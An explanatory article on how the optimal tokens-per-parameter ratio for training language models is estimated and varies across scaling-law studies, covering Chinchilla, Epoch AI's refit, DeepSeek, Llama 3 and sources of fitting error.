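# How the optimal tokens-per-parameter ratio varies in later scaling-law studies

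## What the tokens-per-parameter ratio is and how its optimum is found

The tokens-per-parameter ratio is the number of tokens a language model trains on, D, divided by the number of parameters it has, N. A token is a short word, a fragment of a longer one or a punctuation mark. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and the model uses them to predict text one token at a time. A model with 1 billion parameters that trains on 20 billion tokens has a ratio of 20.

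Twenty is also the best-known value of the ratio. In 2022, researchers at the AI laboratory DeepMind concluded that a fixed amount of computing produces the best model at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. This became known as the Chinchilla rule, after the model they built to test it. Later studies of ordinary text models put the optimum anywhere from below 10 to above 40, and some found that it changes as the amount of computing grows.

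### One budget, two ways to spend it

Developers count training compute, C, in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single additions or multiplications of decimal numbers. For a dense transformer, the standard design in which every parameter takes part in processing every token, C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of FLOPs per parameter per token. Two of these, a multiplication and an addition, are used when the model makes its prediction, and four when training works backwards through the network to find how to adjust the parameter. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the Chinchilla paper, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) checked this approximation against a full count of operations for models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters and found that the two agreed to within about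 10%.

Scaling-law studies measure a model's quality by its loss. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, averaged over the text. More parameters lower the loss, and so does more text, but with C fixed, doubling N means halving D. For example, the compute budget of DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, 5.76×10^23 FLOPs, could train a model with 280 billion parameters on about 340 billion tokens, one with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens, or one with 10 billion parameters on 9.6 trillion tokens. The compute-optimal choice is the combination of N and D that gives the lowest loss for a given C.

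The optimal ratio has a level, which is its value at a given compute budget C, and a slope, which is how it changes as the budget grows. Suppose the optimal parameter count N grows as C^a and the optimal token count D grows as C^b. Then a + b = 1, because the product ND is proportional to C, and the ratio D/N grows as C^(b−a). If both exponents are 0.5, the optimal ratio is the same at every budget.

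### What the Chinchilla study did

The usual advice in 2022 came from a 2020 study by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, who recommended making the model 5.5 times larger and the training text only 1.8 times longer for a tenfold increase in compute. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, had a ratio below 2, and Gopher had a ratio of about 1.

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, from 44 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the optimum in three ways. In the most direct method, they trained each model size for four different lengths, used the training curves to find the run with the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute, and fitted a power law to those runs. Only the other two methods, the parabola method and the surface fit, matter for later studies.

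The parabola method, which Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, break into three steps, goes like this:

1. Choose several compute budgets. At each one, train models of different sizes, giving every model D = C/(6N) tokens so that all of them cost the same. Final loss plotted against model size is an IsoFLOP curve, and it has the shape of a valley.
2. Fit a parabola, L = p(log N)² + q(log N) + r, to each curve. Its lowest point, at log N = −q/(2p), is the estimated optimal size for that budget.
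3. Plot the logarithms of those optimal sizes against the logarithms of the budgets and fit a straight line. Its slope is a, and extending it gives the optimal size for a larger run.

The method needs only school algebra and a least-squares routine, which explains much of its popularity. Real IsoFLOP curves are not quite parabolas, however, and the mismatch can bias the estimated optimum. The method also has to extrapolate far beyond the training runs. Hoffmann and colleagues used nine compute budgets, the largest of them 3×10^21 FLOPs, and Gopher's budget is almost 200 times that.

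The surface fit starts instead from an assumed formula for the loss of any model on any amount of text, the loss law:

L(N,D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and unlimited text, since no model can predict every next word. The term with A is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the term with B is the loss added by finite training text. An optimizer chooses the five constants that minimize the differences between the logarithms of predicted and observed loss across all runs. It scores these differences with a Huber penalty, which grows quadratically for small errors but only linearly for large ones, so that a few outlying runs have less influence on the fit.

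The search can get stuck in a local minimum, so Hoffmann and colleagues repeated it from a grid of 4,500 starting points and kept the best result. Using many starting points still doesn't guarantee the best fit. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) ran the procedure from 3,125 starting points on four published sets of runs, and the resulting fits had errors 2% to 180% above the lowest attainable.

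The exponent of model size, a, was 0.50 by the training curves, 0.49 by the parabola method and 0.46 by the surface fit. All three estimates imply that model size and the amount of training text should grow at about the same rate. The methods agreed less on the best model size for Gopher's budget, which was 67 billion parameters by the training curves and 40 billion by the surface fit. The 40-billion-parameter model would train on about 60 tokens per parameter.

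The team chose a model size at the large end of that range, partly for dataset and computing efficiency. The model, Chinchilla, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, a ratio of 20. It beat Gopher on nearly everything, scoring 67.6% against 60.0% on MMLU, a test of exam-style questions in 57 subjects. This is strong evidence against a ratio of 1, but it doesn't show whether 20 is better than 40, because nobody trained a 40-to-1 model at that budget.

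### Solving for the optimum

The loss law makes the optimum a short calculus problem. Substituting D = C/(6N) leaves a function of N alone:

L(N) = E + A·N^(−α) + B·(6/C)^β·N^β

As N grows the size penalty falls and the data penalty rises. At the lowest point the derivative is zero:

−αA·N^(−α−1) + βB·(6/C)^β·N^(β−1) = 0

Multiply through by N, put D back in, and the condition becomes readable:

α·(A/N^α) = β·(B/D^β)

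Making the model 1% larger shrinks the size penalty by α percent of itself. At a fixed budget it also takes away 1% of the text, which raises the data penalty by β percent of itself. At the optimum the gain and the cost cancel. Solving for N, and then for D, gives

N = G·(C/6)^a and D = G^(−1)·(C/6)^b

with a = β/(α+β), b = α/(α+β) and G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)). Dividing one by the other gives the ratio:

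D/N = G^(−2)·(C/6)^((α−β)/(α+β))

In this formula, the optimal ratio is independent of the budget only if α = β. If α > β, the ratio rises as the budget grows, and if α < β, it falls. A constant ratio is therefore an empirical finding about the two exponents, and even a small difference between them can add up to a large change in the ratio when budgets span many powers of ten.

When α = β, the optimal ratio is (B/A)^(1/α), so its value still depends on the fitted values of A, B and α. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* that, with α near 0.35, the ratio is 20 only if B is about 2.85 times A. A and B come from a fit to runs on one dataset, with one architecture and one tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. With exponents of this size, doubling B alone would multiply the optimal ratio by about seven,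 so another dataset or tokenizer could easily have a different optimum.

### Epoch AI's refit

The constants in the Chinchilla paper turned out to be wrong, and the correction makes a good worked example. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, all at the research organisation Epoch AI, did not have the original losses. They recovered them from a figure in the paper, reading model size and compute from the position of each dot and loss from its colour, to within about 0.01. That yielded 245 runs. They set aside five outliers with very little text per parameter and repeated the surface fit on the other 240:

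L(N,D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

For Chinchilla's budget of 5.76×10^23 FLOPs, C/6 = 9.6×10^22. αA/βB is 167.6/762.9, or 0.220. Raising it to the power 1/0.7136 gives G ≈ 0.120, so G^(−2) ≈ 69.9. The exponent on compute is (0.3478 − 0.3658)/0.7136 ≈ −0.025, and 9.6×10^22 to that power is about 0.263. The optimal ratio is therefore 69.9 × 0.263 ≈ 18.4. This corresponds to about 72 billion parameters trained on 1.33 trillion tokens, which is very close to the model DeepMind built.

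Loss changes little near that point. At the same budget, the formula predicts a loss of 1.974 at the optimum and 1.976 at 40 tokens per parameter. Missing the best ratio by a factor of two therefore does little harm to a model, but such small differences in loss also make the optimum hard to locate.

The problems in the 2022 paper came partly from rounding. It printed β as 0.28 where the fit had produced 0.2849, which alone inflates the data penalty by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. More seriously, when fitting the constants, the original team averaged the errors over runs instead of summing them, which made the values so small that the optimiser stopped before it had converged. The team confirmed this after Besiroglu and colleagues published the first version of their paper.

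The early stop also explains why the paper's range for a, 0.454 to 0.455, was so narrow. That precision would have required about 600,000 training runs. The early stop also explains why the original surface fit led to a recommendation of so much more text than the paper's other two methods did. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that the fit implied about 70 tokens per parameter.

The table gives the optimal ratio for four model sizes. The first three columns follow from the token counts in the Chinchilla paper, and the last follows from Epoch AI's constants.

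| Parameters | Training curves | Parabola method | Surface fit, original | Surface fit, Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 | 20 | 27 | 23 |
| 10 billion | 21 | 22 | 41 | 20 |
| 67 billion | 22 | 25 | 61 | 18 |
| 1 trillion | 21 | 27 | 94 | 16 |

In the original surface fit, the ratio more than tripled between 1 billion and 1 trillion parameters. In the refit it declines slowly, and even that decline may not be real. The exponent behind it is −0.025, and the standard error that Besiroglu and colleagues report for a implies an uncertainty of about 0.036 on that exponent. The individual constants are less stable than the ratio they produce. Putting the five outliers back raises B from 2,085 to 12,530, but β also rises, and the optimal ratio moves only to 25.6.

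Even the value of N can be ambiguous. Schaeffer and colleagues noticed that the model sizes listed in the Chinchilla paper differ by up to 15.2% from those calculated from the models' dimensions. They repeated Epoch AI's fit with three versions of the parameter count. Each time, the optimum stayed around 20 tokens per parameter, falling by between 0.6 and 1.2 for every tenfold increase in compute.

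They found that an error of the same percentage in every model's parameter count shifts the level but does not change the slope. Adding or subtracting a fixed number of parameters does change the slope. Leaving out the embedding parameters (the table that turns tokens into numbers) has roughly this effect, because they make up a much larger share of a small model than of a large one. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) attributes much of the gap between the 2020 advice and Chinchilla's to this omission, combined with the small scale of the earlier experiments.

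### Training past the optimum on purpose

Many developers ignore the compute-optimal ratio because it minimises loss for a given training budget but leaves out the cost of running the model. That cost per token rises with N, so a developer who expects heavy use can choose a smaller model and train it for much longer. Meta's Llama 3 8B, released in April 2024, has 8 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,900 per parameter. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the smaller models in the family perform better than compute-optimal models that cost the same to run.

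Meta could have reached a lower loss with the same training compute by training a larger model than Llama 3 8B on less text, so the 8B model's ratio of 1,900 is not evidence that the optimum has moved from 20. The larger model would also have cost more to run. Czech and colleagues note that developers usually overtrain small and medium-sized production models deliberately, but still often train the largest models close to the compute-optimal point.

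## Whether better training data lowers the optimal ratio

In a 2024 paper on its model DeepSeek LLM, DeepSeek proposed that the better the training data, the more of any additional compute should go into a larger model rather than more text. Others have since repeated this as a rule that models trained on good data need fewer tokens per parameter. There is little evidence for either version, and the largest relevant experiment found no effect.

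### DeepSeek's three datasets

DeepSeek used the parabola method, with eight compute budgets from 10^17 to 3×10^20 FLOPs and ten combinations of model size and text at each, according to *A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* (2023). The fit for the company's own data was

M = 0.1715·C^0.5243 and D = 5.8316·C^0.4757

M is the compute that the model uses per token during training, leaving out its embedding table, so C = M·D. Since C ≈ 6ND, N ≈ M/6 and

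D/N ≈ 6D/M ≈ 204·C^(−0.0486)

At 10^20 FLOPs the formula gives 875 million parameters and 19 billion tokens, a ratio of about 22. At 10^24 FLOPs it gives 109 billion parameters and 1.5 trillion tokens, a ratio of about 14. The 10^24 budget is more than 3,000 times the largest in the experiment, so the ratio of 14 is a long extrapolation.

Dividing M by 6 also gives only an approximate parameter count. M includes attention, the step in which a model compares tokens with one another, and these comparisons use compute but no parameters, so M/6 overstates the parameter count and understates the ratio. Leaving out the embedding table has the opposite effect. Both errors are proportionally largest in small models, so they distort how the ratio changes with scale as well as its value.

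DeepSeek repeated the experiment on an earlier version of its own data and on OpenWebText2, a public collection of web pages. Czech and colleagues list the exponents below, and the last column is derived from them.

| Training data | a | b | Optimal ratio from 10^20 to 10^24 FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, early data | 0.450 | 0.550 | rises 2.5-fold |
| DeepSeek, later data | 0.524 | 0.476 | falls by 36% |
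| OpenWebText2 | 0.578 | 0.422 | falls by 76% |

Li, Wei and colleagues recount in *ScalingFilter* (2024) that DeepSeek's early data was the poorest of the three datasets and that OpenWebText2 gave the highest exponent a, so a seems to rise with data quality. But with only three datasets, a would fall in the expected order one time in six even if it had nothing to do with quality. The choice of method matters at least as much. Czech and colleagues also list the 2020 Kaplan study under OpenWebText2, with an a of 0.73, while Tomer Porian and colleagues got close to 0.5 on that dataset in 2024. That difference is larger than the one between DeepSeek's results on its best and worst data.

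The exponents also describe only how the ratio changes with compute. Guo (2024), in *More Compute Is What You Need*, cites DeepSeek for the statement that higher-quality data requires fewer tokens per parameter, but that is a claim about the ratio's level, which the exponents don't determine. If the ratio rises with compute on poor data and falls on good data, the two lines cross at some budget, which can't be calculated from the exponents alone, and below that budget the good data has the higher ratio.

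### The proposed mechanism

The relative sizes of α and β can explain DeepSeek's result. Since a = β/(α+β), a higher a means that β is larger relative to α. The exponents in the table imply a β/α of 0.82 for the early data, 1.10 for the later data and 1.37 for OpenWebText2. On this account, the penalty for limited training text shrinks quickly as clean tokens are added. Most of the remaining penalty comes from limited model size, so extra compute helps more when it goes toward a larger model than toward more tokens. In DeepSeek's own words, good data implies "logical clarity and less predictive difficulty after sufficient training".

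Li and colleagues used this idea to filter training text. They scored each document by how much better a large model predicts it than a small one, using the 774-million-parameter and 124-million-parameter versions of GPT-2. They kept the top 70% of documents and trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 25 billion tokens from them. It averaged 51.3% on a set of standard tests, compared with 48.2% for a model trained on randomly chosen documents and 50.7% for one trained on documents selected by a conventional quality classifier.

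The filter evidently finds useful text, but its success is little evidence about the optimal ratio. Li and colleagues assumed DeepSeek's finding and trained no models at different ratios to check it. Their derivation links a steeper fall in loss with model size to a higher a, but it changes a while holding A and α+β fixed. Under that assumption, a higher a means a lower α, which makes the model-size penalty larger at every realistic size and so leaves more of it for a bigger model to remove. Real datasets need not share the same A, and fitted coefficients and exponents tend to change together, as B and β did when Besiroglu and colleagues put five outlying runs back into their fit.

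Li and colleagues also compared GPT-2 models of several sizes on different kinds of text. Loss fell faster with size on Wikipedia, books and curated web pages than on unfiltered web pages. But these models were all trained on the same data, so the comparison shows that larger models gain more on some test texts, not how much text a model should train on.

### Experiments that changed the data

Pandey (2024), in *gzip Predicts Data-dependent Scaling Laws*, generated training data from six artificial grammars, some much more complicated than others. Each grammar is a set of rules that produces sequences of tokens by random choice. To measure complexity, Pandey compressed the output with gzip, a common file-compression program, and divided the compressed size by the original size. Pandey then trained models of six sizes, from 4.2 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on 100,000 to 100 million tokens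 from each grammar.

Surface fits to these runs gave very different exponents. For the simplest data, which gzip shrank to 12% of its size, α was 1.05 and β was 1.31, so a was about 0.55. For the most complex data, which shrank only to 60%, α was 0.56 and β was 0.14, so a was about 0.20. With a at 0.20, the optimal ratio would quadruple with every tenfold increase in compute. The pattern persisted when Pandey gave every grammar the same vocabulary. When the grammars differed but compressed about equally well, the exponents barely changed.

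So the optimal ratio shifts toward more data per parameter when the data is harder to compress, which agrees with DeepSeek's claim if good data is predictable data. But the fits are weak. Four of the five that Pandey lists have a negative E, one of them −1,693, although E represents a loss that cannot be below zero. The experiment also barely reached the ratios at issue. Only one of the 36 combinations of model size and training length, the smallest model on the most text, had more than 20 tokens per parameter.

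Predictability is a poor proxy for quality, since a page of repeated boilerplate is easy to predict and compresses well. Li and colleagues similarly note that filters keeping only the text a model predicts easily favour simple, repetitive text, from which a model learns little.

A much larger experiment on real web pages suggests the opposite. For *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), researchers at Apple trained over 500 models on 11 datasets drawn from two pools of web text, DCLM-RefinedWeb and Nemotron-CC. The models had 50 million to 6.6 billion parameters and were trained on 1.1 billion to 152 billion tokens. Some datasets were unfiltered, some were selected by existing quality classifiers, and others contained the documents most similar to questions from standard benchmarks. The researchers then fitted a surface to the results for each dataset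 to find its optimum.

Models trained on the benchmark-matched text needed only about a fifth of the compute to reach the scores of models trained on unfiltered text. Yet the optimal ratio was typically 10 to 12 tokens per parameter in both pools. It showed no significant trend with compute, and the ratios for the different selection methods agreed within the uncertainty.

This is hard to reconcile with a strong effect of data quality. If two datasets had the exponents that DeepSeek reported for its early data and for OpenWebText2, one dataset's optimal ratio would grow nearly sixfold relative to the other's between 10^19 and 10^22 FLOPs, the range of the Apple study. A difference that large should have been visible. DeepSeek's fit for its later data implies a smaller decline in the optimal ratio, 28% over the same range, which could be within the uncertainty.

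The drop from Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter to 10 or 12 is also not evidence that better data lowers the optimal ratio, because the unfiltered datasets had the same low ratio. In 2023 the chip company Cerebras, while preparing its Cerebras-GPT models, found an optimum of 20 to 30 on the Pile, a public collection of web pages, books, scientific papers and code. The two teams also used different model designs and training settings, so the difference between their results can't be attributed to the text.

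### Measuring quality before and after the fit

The Apple team measured data quality independently, by the resulting models' benchmark scores, but this measure depends on the choice of benchmarks. On the DCLM-RefinedWeb pool, models trained on text matched to ten standard tests scored 66.5 on those tests, compared with 64.8 for models trained on text selected by a leading classifier. On 39 other tests, they scored 44.2, compared with 46.3 for the classifier's selection. There may therefore be no single ranking of datasets by quality that an exponent could track.

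Other researchers have used the exponents as evidence about data quality. In *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space*, Wadell, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) trained models on molecules written as strings of characters. Their fit had an α/β of 1.75, with a 95% range of 1.34 to 2.30, which means the optimal amount of data grows much faster than the optimal model size. Citing DeepSeek among others, they concluded that their training data probably lacked quality or coverage. They had some separate evidence for this, since the training set covered a limited range of chemistry. But because they inferred poor data from the exponents, their study can't also test whether poor data causes such exponents.

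### What the model trains on and what the loss is measured on

Every scaling study uses text both to train models and to measure their loss. Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, separated these two uses. They trained models with 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine budgets from 6×10^18 to 3×10^21 FLOPs. About 58% of the training documents were rich in facts and 20% contained code. They then measured loss on the correct answers in 19 test sets, some for factual knowledge and others for code.

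The optimal ratio depended on what the models were tested on. For knowledge questions, the best choice was a larger model trained on less text than the Llama 3 scaling law gives, and for code it was a smaller model trained on more. Both results came from the same trained models, so the training data cannot explain the difference by itself.

Roberts and colleagues also varied the training mixture, but only at the smallest budget, with 16 models trained on each version. As the share of code rose from about 11% to more than 80%, the optimum for code shifted towards larger models. More factual text had a similar effect on the optimum for knowledge, though the results were noisier.

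The loss law gives a reason to expect this direction. Suppose, as a simplification, that only the code in a mixture helps a model write code. If code makes up a share s of the tokens, the model has seen sD useful tokens, and the data penalty becomes B/(sD)^β. Putting this into the formula for the optimum multiplies the ratio by s^(−2a). With a near 0.5, doubling the share of code roughly halves the optimal total number of tokens per parameter, because each token is twice as likely to be code.

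This may also explain why filtering did not move the ratio in the Apple study. The researchers found each dataset's optimum by measuring loss on held-out text from the same dataset. Filtering therefore changed the training text and the test text together, so all the training text counted as relevant both before and after. The study's constant ratio of 10 to 12 doesn't rule out the possibility that better-matched data lowers the optimal ratio for a fixed target, such as a particular set of exam questions.

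Studies disagree about whether code favours more parameters or more data, and the same distinction helps explain why. Pandey found that real code compresses much better than ordinary prose and predicted that code models should be larger and train on fewer tokens than the Chinchilla rule suggests. Three earlier studies, including a check by Hoffmann and colleagues, had found that code slightly favours parameters, but Roberts and colleagues found that it favours data. Hoffmann and colleagues trained and tested on code, whereas code was only a fifth of the main training mixture used by Roberts and colleagues. With so little code in the mixture, a model needs many tokens in total to be trained on enough code.

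Part of the disagreement remains, since the optimal model was larger for knowledge questions than for code even when factual text and code made up equal shares of their respective mixtures. Roberts and colleagues suggest that facts take more parameters to store because they are harder to compress than code. Pandey's rule predicts the opposite effect, with more tokens per parameter for text that is harder to compress. Neither account has been tested thoroughly on real code, because Roberts and colleagues varied the mixture only at a single small budget and Pandey extrapolated the prediction for code from artificial grammars.

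For ordinary scaling studies, the choice of held-out text may matter more than any of this. Roberts and colleagues evaluated the same models on three common validation sets, two of web pages and one of code, and found the optimum for each. With their main training mixture, the best model size differed between validation sets by over 30% at the smallest budget and by more than 10% at each of the three largest. For some other mixtures the difference reached almost 50%.

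At a fixed compute budget, the ratio falls with the square of the model size. If the optimal model is 50% larger, the ratio is 2.25 times lower, so 20 tokens per parameter becomes about 9. If it is 10% larger, 20 becomes about 17. Two teams that train the same models on the same data could therefore report noticeably different optimal ratios if one measures loss on web pages and the other on code.

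## The Llama 3 fit and the uncertainty of extrapolated ratios

Meta planned its largest Llama 3 model around an optimum of about 41 tokens per parameter, twice the Chinchilla value. Different training text or a different validation set could account for some of that gap. But Meta extrapolated the ratio from a line fitted to much smaller models, without observing it in an experiment, and a slight change in the line's slope changes the ratio a lot.

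### How Meta arrived at 41

Meta's team trained models of 40 million to 16 billion parameters at compute budgets from 6×10^18 to 10^22 FLOPs and applied the parabola method, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. The team then fitted a power law to the number of tokens at each minimum, which the paper's text gives as

D = 0.29·C^0.53

Meta extended this line to its flagship model's budget of 3.8×10^25 FLOPs, 3,800 times the largest budget it had tested. The result was 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, or 41 tokens per parameter. The flagship has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, a ratio of 38.5.

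With C = 3.8×10^25, the printed formula instead gives 10.5 trillion tokens and a ratio of only 17. Czech and colleagues quote the paper's exponent as 0.537, and they got 0.5368 when they repeated the fit on points read from Meta's graph of IsoFLOP curves. An exponent of 0.537 gives a result close to Meta's stated optimum, so the printed 0.53 is evidently 0.537 truncated.

| | Tokens | Parameters | Ratio |
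|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0.53 | 10.5 trillion | 605 billion | 17 |
| b = 0.537 | 15.8 trillion | 401 billion | 39 |
| Meta's stated optimum | 16.55 trillion | 402 billion | 41 |

A difference of 0.007 in the exponent more than doubles the ratio. It multiplies D by C^0.007, which is 1.51 at this budget. Since N = C/(6D), the ratio D/N is 6D²/C, so it grows by a factor of 1.51², or 2.3.

This example overstates the uncertainty. Changing b while holding 0.29 fixed rotates the line around C = 1 FLOP, far below any real training run, so the line also shifts away from the data. When the uncertainty in the slope comes from the data, the line pivots near the middle of the tested range, about 2.4×10^20 FLOPs. An error of 0.007 in b then changes the ratio at Meta's target by only 18%, while an error of 0.02 changes it by a factor of about 1.6, from 41 to either 26 or 66.

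Within the range that Meta tested, the line with b = 0.537 gives a ratio of 12 tokens per parameter at the smallest compute budget and 21 at the largest. The ratio at the largest budget agrees with Chinchilla, perhaps partly by luck, since the two teams used different text and tokenizers. The ratio grows as C^0.074, or 19% for every tenfold increase in compute, so the long extrapolation beyond the tested range nearly doubles it.

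### Why parabolas miss the minimum

Czech and colleagues argue that the parabola method pushed Meta's estimate up. When α = β, an IsoFLOP curve is symmetric on a logarithmic scale, so a fitted parabola finds the curve's minimum. When α and β differ, one side of the curve is steeper, and because a parabola is symmetric, the fitted parabola's minimum shifts away from that side.

The parabola method misestimates the optimum even with perfect data. Czech and colleagues generated noise-free losses from the original Chinchilla formula, with α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, and sampled each curve from one-eighth to eight times the optimum. Extended to 10^24 FLOPs, the parabola method gave 3.92 trillion tokens, while the true optimum was 4.04 trillion. A wider range of model sizes increased the error, as did a larger gap between the exponents. With α three times β, the same sampling gave 14% too few tokens.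 The percentage error is the same at every budget, so it changes the level of the optimal ratio but not its slope.

Poorly centred experiments cause a second error. A team has to choose its model sizes before it knows where the minimum is. If its guesses are off by the same factor at every budget, again only the level of the fit is wrong. In one simulation with symmetric curves, centring every curve on three times the optimal token count raised the final estimate by just 2.6%. But if the guesses get worse as budgets grow, the slope is wrong too, and the error grows the further the fit is extrapolated.

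The parabola method gave about 60% more tokens at the target budget than a surface fit to the same Meta data points. Dividing Meta's 16.55 trillion tokens by 1.6 gives 10.3 trillion tokens for about 610 billion parameters, a ratio of roughly 17. Dividing Meta's ratio of 41 by 1.6 squared gives 16. Both results are calculated from a rounded percentage and are not published estimates. Their similarity to the 17 from the shortened exponent is a coincidence.

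The surface fit also gives a much smaller rise. Its β is about 0.97 times its α, which implies that the optimal ratio grows by about 13% between 10^22 FLOPs and Meta's target.

Two results give good reason to prefer the lower estimate. When Czech and colleagues removed off-centre points and budgets whose curves had no clear valley, the parabola method gave almost the same estimate as the surface fit. In simulations where neither method was biased, the parabola method's exponents had about eight times the variance of the surface fit's.

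When Meta's experiment was simulated with sampling that drifted off centre, the simulation produced only a small fraction of the error found in the real data, so Meta's curves must have had other irregularities. On the Chinchilla runs, the same cleaning reduced the disagreement between the methods but did not remove it. The surface fit also depends on the loss law, which Czech and colleagues assume to be correct.

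### What a wrong ratio costs

To measure the effect of the error, Czech and colleagues calculated how much compute the best choice of N and D would have saved while reaching the same loss. For Llama 3, the saving was 6.5% of the budget. They estimated its value at $1.4 million, with a 90% interval of $412,000 to $2.9 million, assuming that Nvidia H100s cost $2 an hour and run at half their peak speed.

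The loss law shows why the cost is so low. Suppose α = β, so that the two penalties are equal at the optimum. If the ratio is too high by a factor r, the model is too small by √r and the text too long by √r. One penalty grows by r^(α/2) and the other shrinks by the same factor, so their sum grows by

m = (r^(α/2) + r^(−α/2))/2

The lowest achievable sum falls as C^(−α/2), so the wasted share of compute is 1 − m^(−2/α). With α = 0.35:

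| Ratio wrong by a factor of | Compute wasted |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4% |
| 2.56 | 7% |
| 4 | 15% |
| 10 | 36% |
| 20 | 53% |

The factor of 2.56 corresponds to a token count 60% too high, and the result is close to the 6.5% calculated for Llama 3. From Gopher to Chinchilla, the ratio rose by a factor of about 20, from 1 to 20. That change therefore brought a very large gain, while choosing between 17 and 41 makes only a modest difference.

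Meta's team found that its IsoFLOP curves became flatter around the minimum as the budget grew, concluded that small changes in the balance of parameters and tokens would matter little, and settled on 405 billion parameters. In the formula above, the curves flatten because both penalties shrink as C grows. The same proportional error in the balance therefore makes a smaller difference to the loss and is harder to detect, but it still wastes the same percentage of a much larger budget.

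### Errors that look like drift

Meta's optimal ratio rises with compute, whereas DeepSeek's falls. The ratio for transformers also falls in Maximilian Beck and colleagues' study of the xLSTM architecture. An error that affects small models more than large ones can produce either trend.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues showed how large the effect can be in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024). They imitated the setup of the 2020 Kaplan study and then corrected it in stages, using over 900 training runs with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters on two datasets, OpenWebText2 and RefinedWeb, a much larger collection of web pages. The table gives the exponent a and the range of optimal ratios across their compute budgets.

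| Setup | a, OpenWebText2 | Ratios | a, RefinedWeb | Ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the Kaplan study | 0.864 | 5–2,617 | 0.835 | 8–1,536 |
| Output layer counted | 0.699 | 8–262 | 0.706 | 9–232 |
| Warm-up shortened | 0.603 | 7–55 | 0.602 | 7–50 |
| Learning-rate decay added | 0.574 | 7–42 | 0.571 | 10–39 |
| Settings tuned, no decay | 0.518 | 11–22 | 0.497 | 14–16 |

The output layer turns a model's internal numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving this layer out of the count, as the Kaplan team did, understates compute by about 10% for the larger models and 90% for the smallest.

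Warm-up is the start of training, when the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) rises to its full value. In the Kaplan setup, it lasted 1.57 billion tokens for every model. The small models needed about that many tokens or fewer for their entire training, so the warm-up made them train longer than they should have.

The final correction was to tune the learning rate, the optimizer's settings and the batch size, which is the number of tokens processed between weight updates. With the original batch size of about 524,000 tokens, the small models got only a few hundred updates.

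All three errors made small models appear to need more tokens per parameter, so the ratio seemed to fall steeply as compute grew. Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected the learning-rate decay schedule instead, but the schedule made little difference. On the same RefinedWeb data, the corrections together cut the predicted optimal model size for Chinchilla's compute budget from 3 trillion parameters to 77 billion.

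After tuning, the two datasets gave similar results. The 95% interval for a was 0.49 to 0.54 on OpenWebText2 and 0.49 to 0.50 on RefinedWeb. Porian and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's higher value on OpenWebText2, 0.578, came from repeated data rather than better text, since the dataset has only about 30 billion tokens. At DeepSeek's largest budget, a ratio of 20 tokens per parameter requires 32 billion tokens. The smaller models on that IsoFLOP curve would have needed more, and training on repeated data would have put them at a disadvantage.

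The wider of the two intervals also shows that b could easily be wrong by 0.02. That interval came from compute budgets spanning a 2,000-fold range, slightly larger than Meta's range.

These mistakes probably do not explain Meta's rising ratio. Their effects shrink as models grow, and Porian and colleagues' largest budget was only about four times Meta's smallest. Meta used a fixed warm-up of 2,000 steps, but with its smallest batch that is 0.5 billion tokens, about a seventh of the optimal training length at its lowest budget. An overlong warm-up would also have made the ratio fall as compute increased.

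Miscounted parameters can make the optimal ratio appear to rise or fall with compute. Schaeffer and colleagues tested this by adding a fixed number to every Chinchilla parameter count or subtracting it. The largest number they used, 40 million, was about 0.3% of the biggest model's count but nearly all of the smallest's. Subtracting it spreads the small models further apart on a logarithmic scale, so loss seems to fall more slowly with size, and the fitted α dropped to 0.20. Adding it raised α to 0.48. With β at Epoch AI's value of 0.366, the optimal ratio halves with every tenfold increase in compute if α is 0.20 and grows by 37% if α is 0.48. Random errors in the counts mainly widened the uncertainty, though they also raised the ratio overall.

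A surface fit can go wrong for another reason, which Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, analyse mathematically. Suppose a team trains every model at the same ratio k, so that D = kN. If α and β are equal, the loss law becomes

L = E + (A + B/k^α)/N^α

The runs determine the sum in brackets but not A and B separately, and the optimal ratio depends on B/A. When α and β are close but not equal, the data can in principle separate A and B, but small errors in the measured losses produce large errors in the constants.

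Kricheli and colleagues compared two experimental designs, using models of 5 million to 77 million parameters. One used 12 fixed ratios between 1 and 5, and the other combined ten model sizes with 12 amounts of text. Fits to runs from the second design predicted the loss of held-out runs better in 97.3% of 1,500 comparisons. On Wikipedia text, the first design gave a = 0.36 and the second a = 0.68. With every tenfold increase in compute, the optimal ratio would nearly double under the first estimate and fall by more than half under the second.

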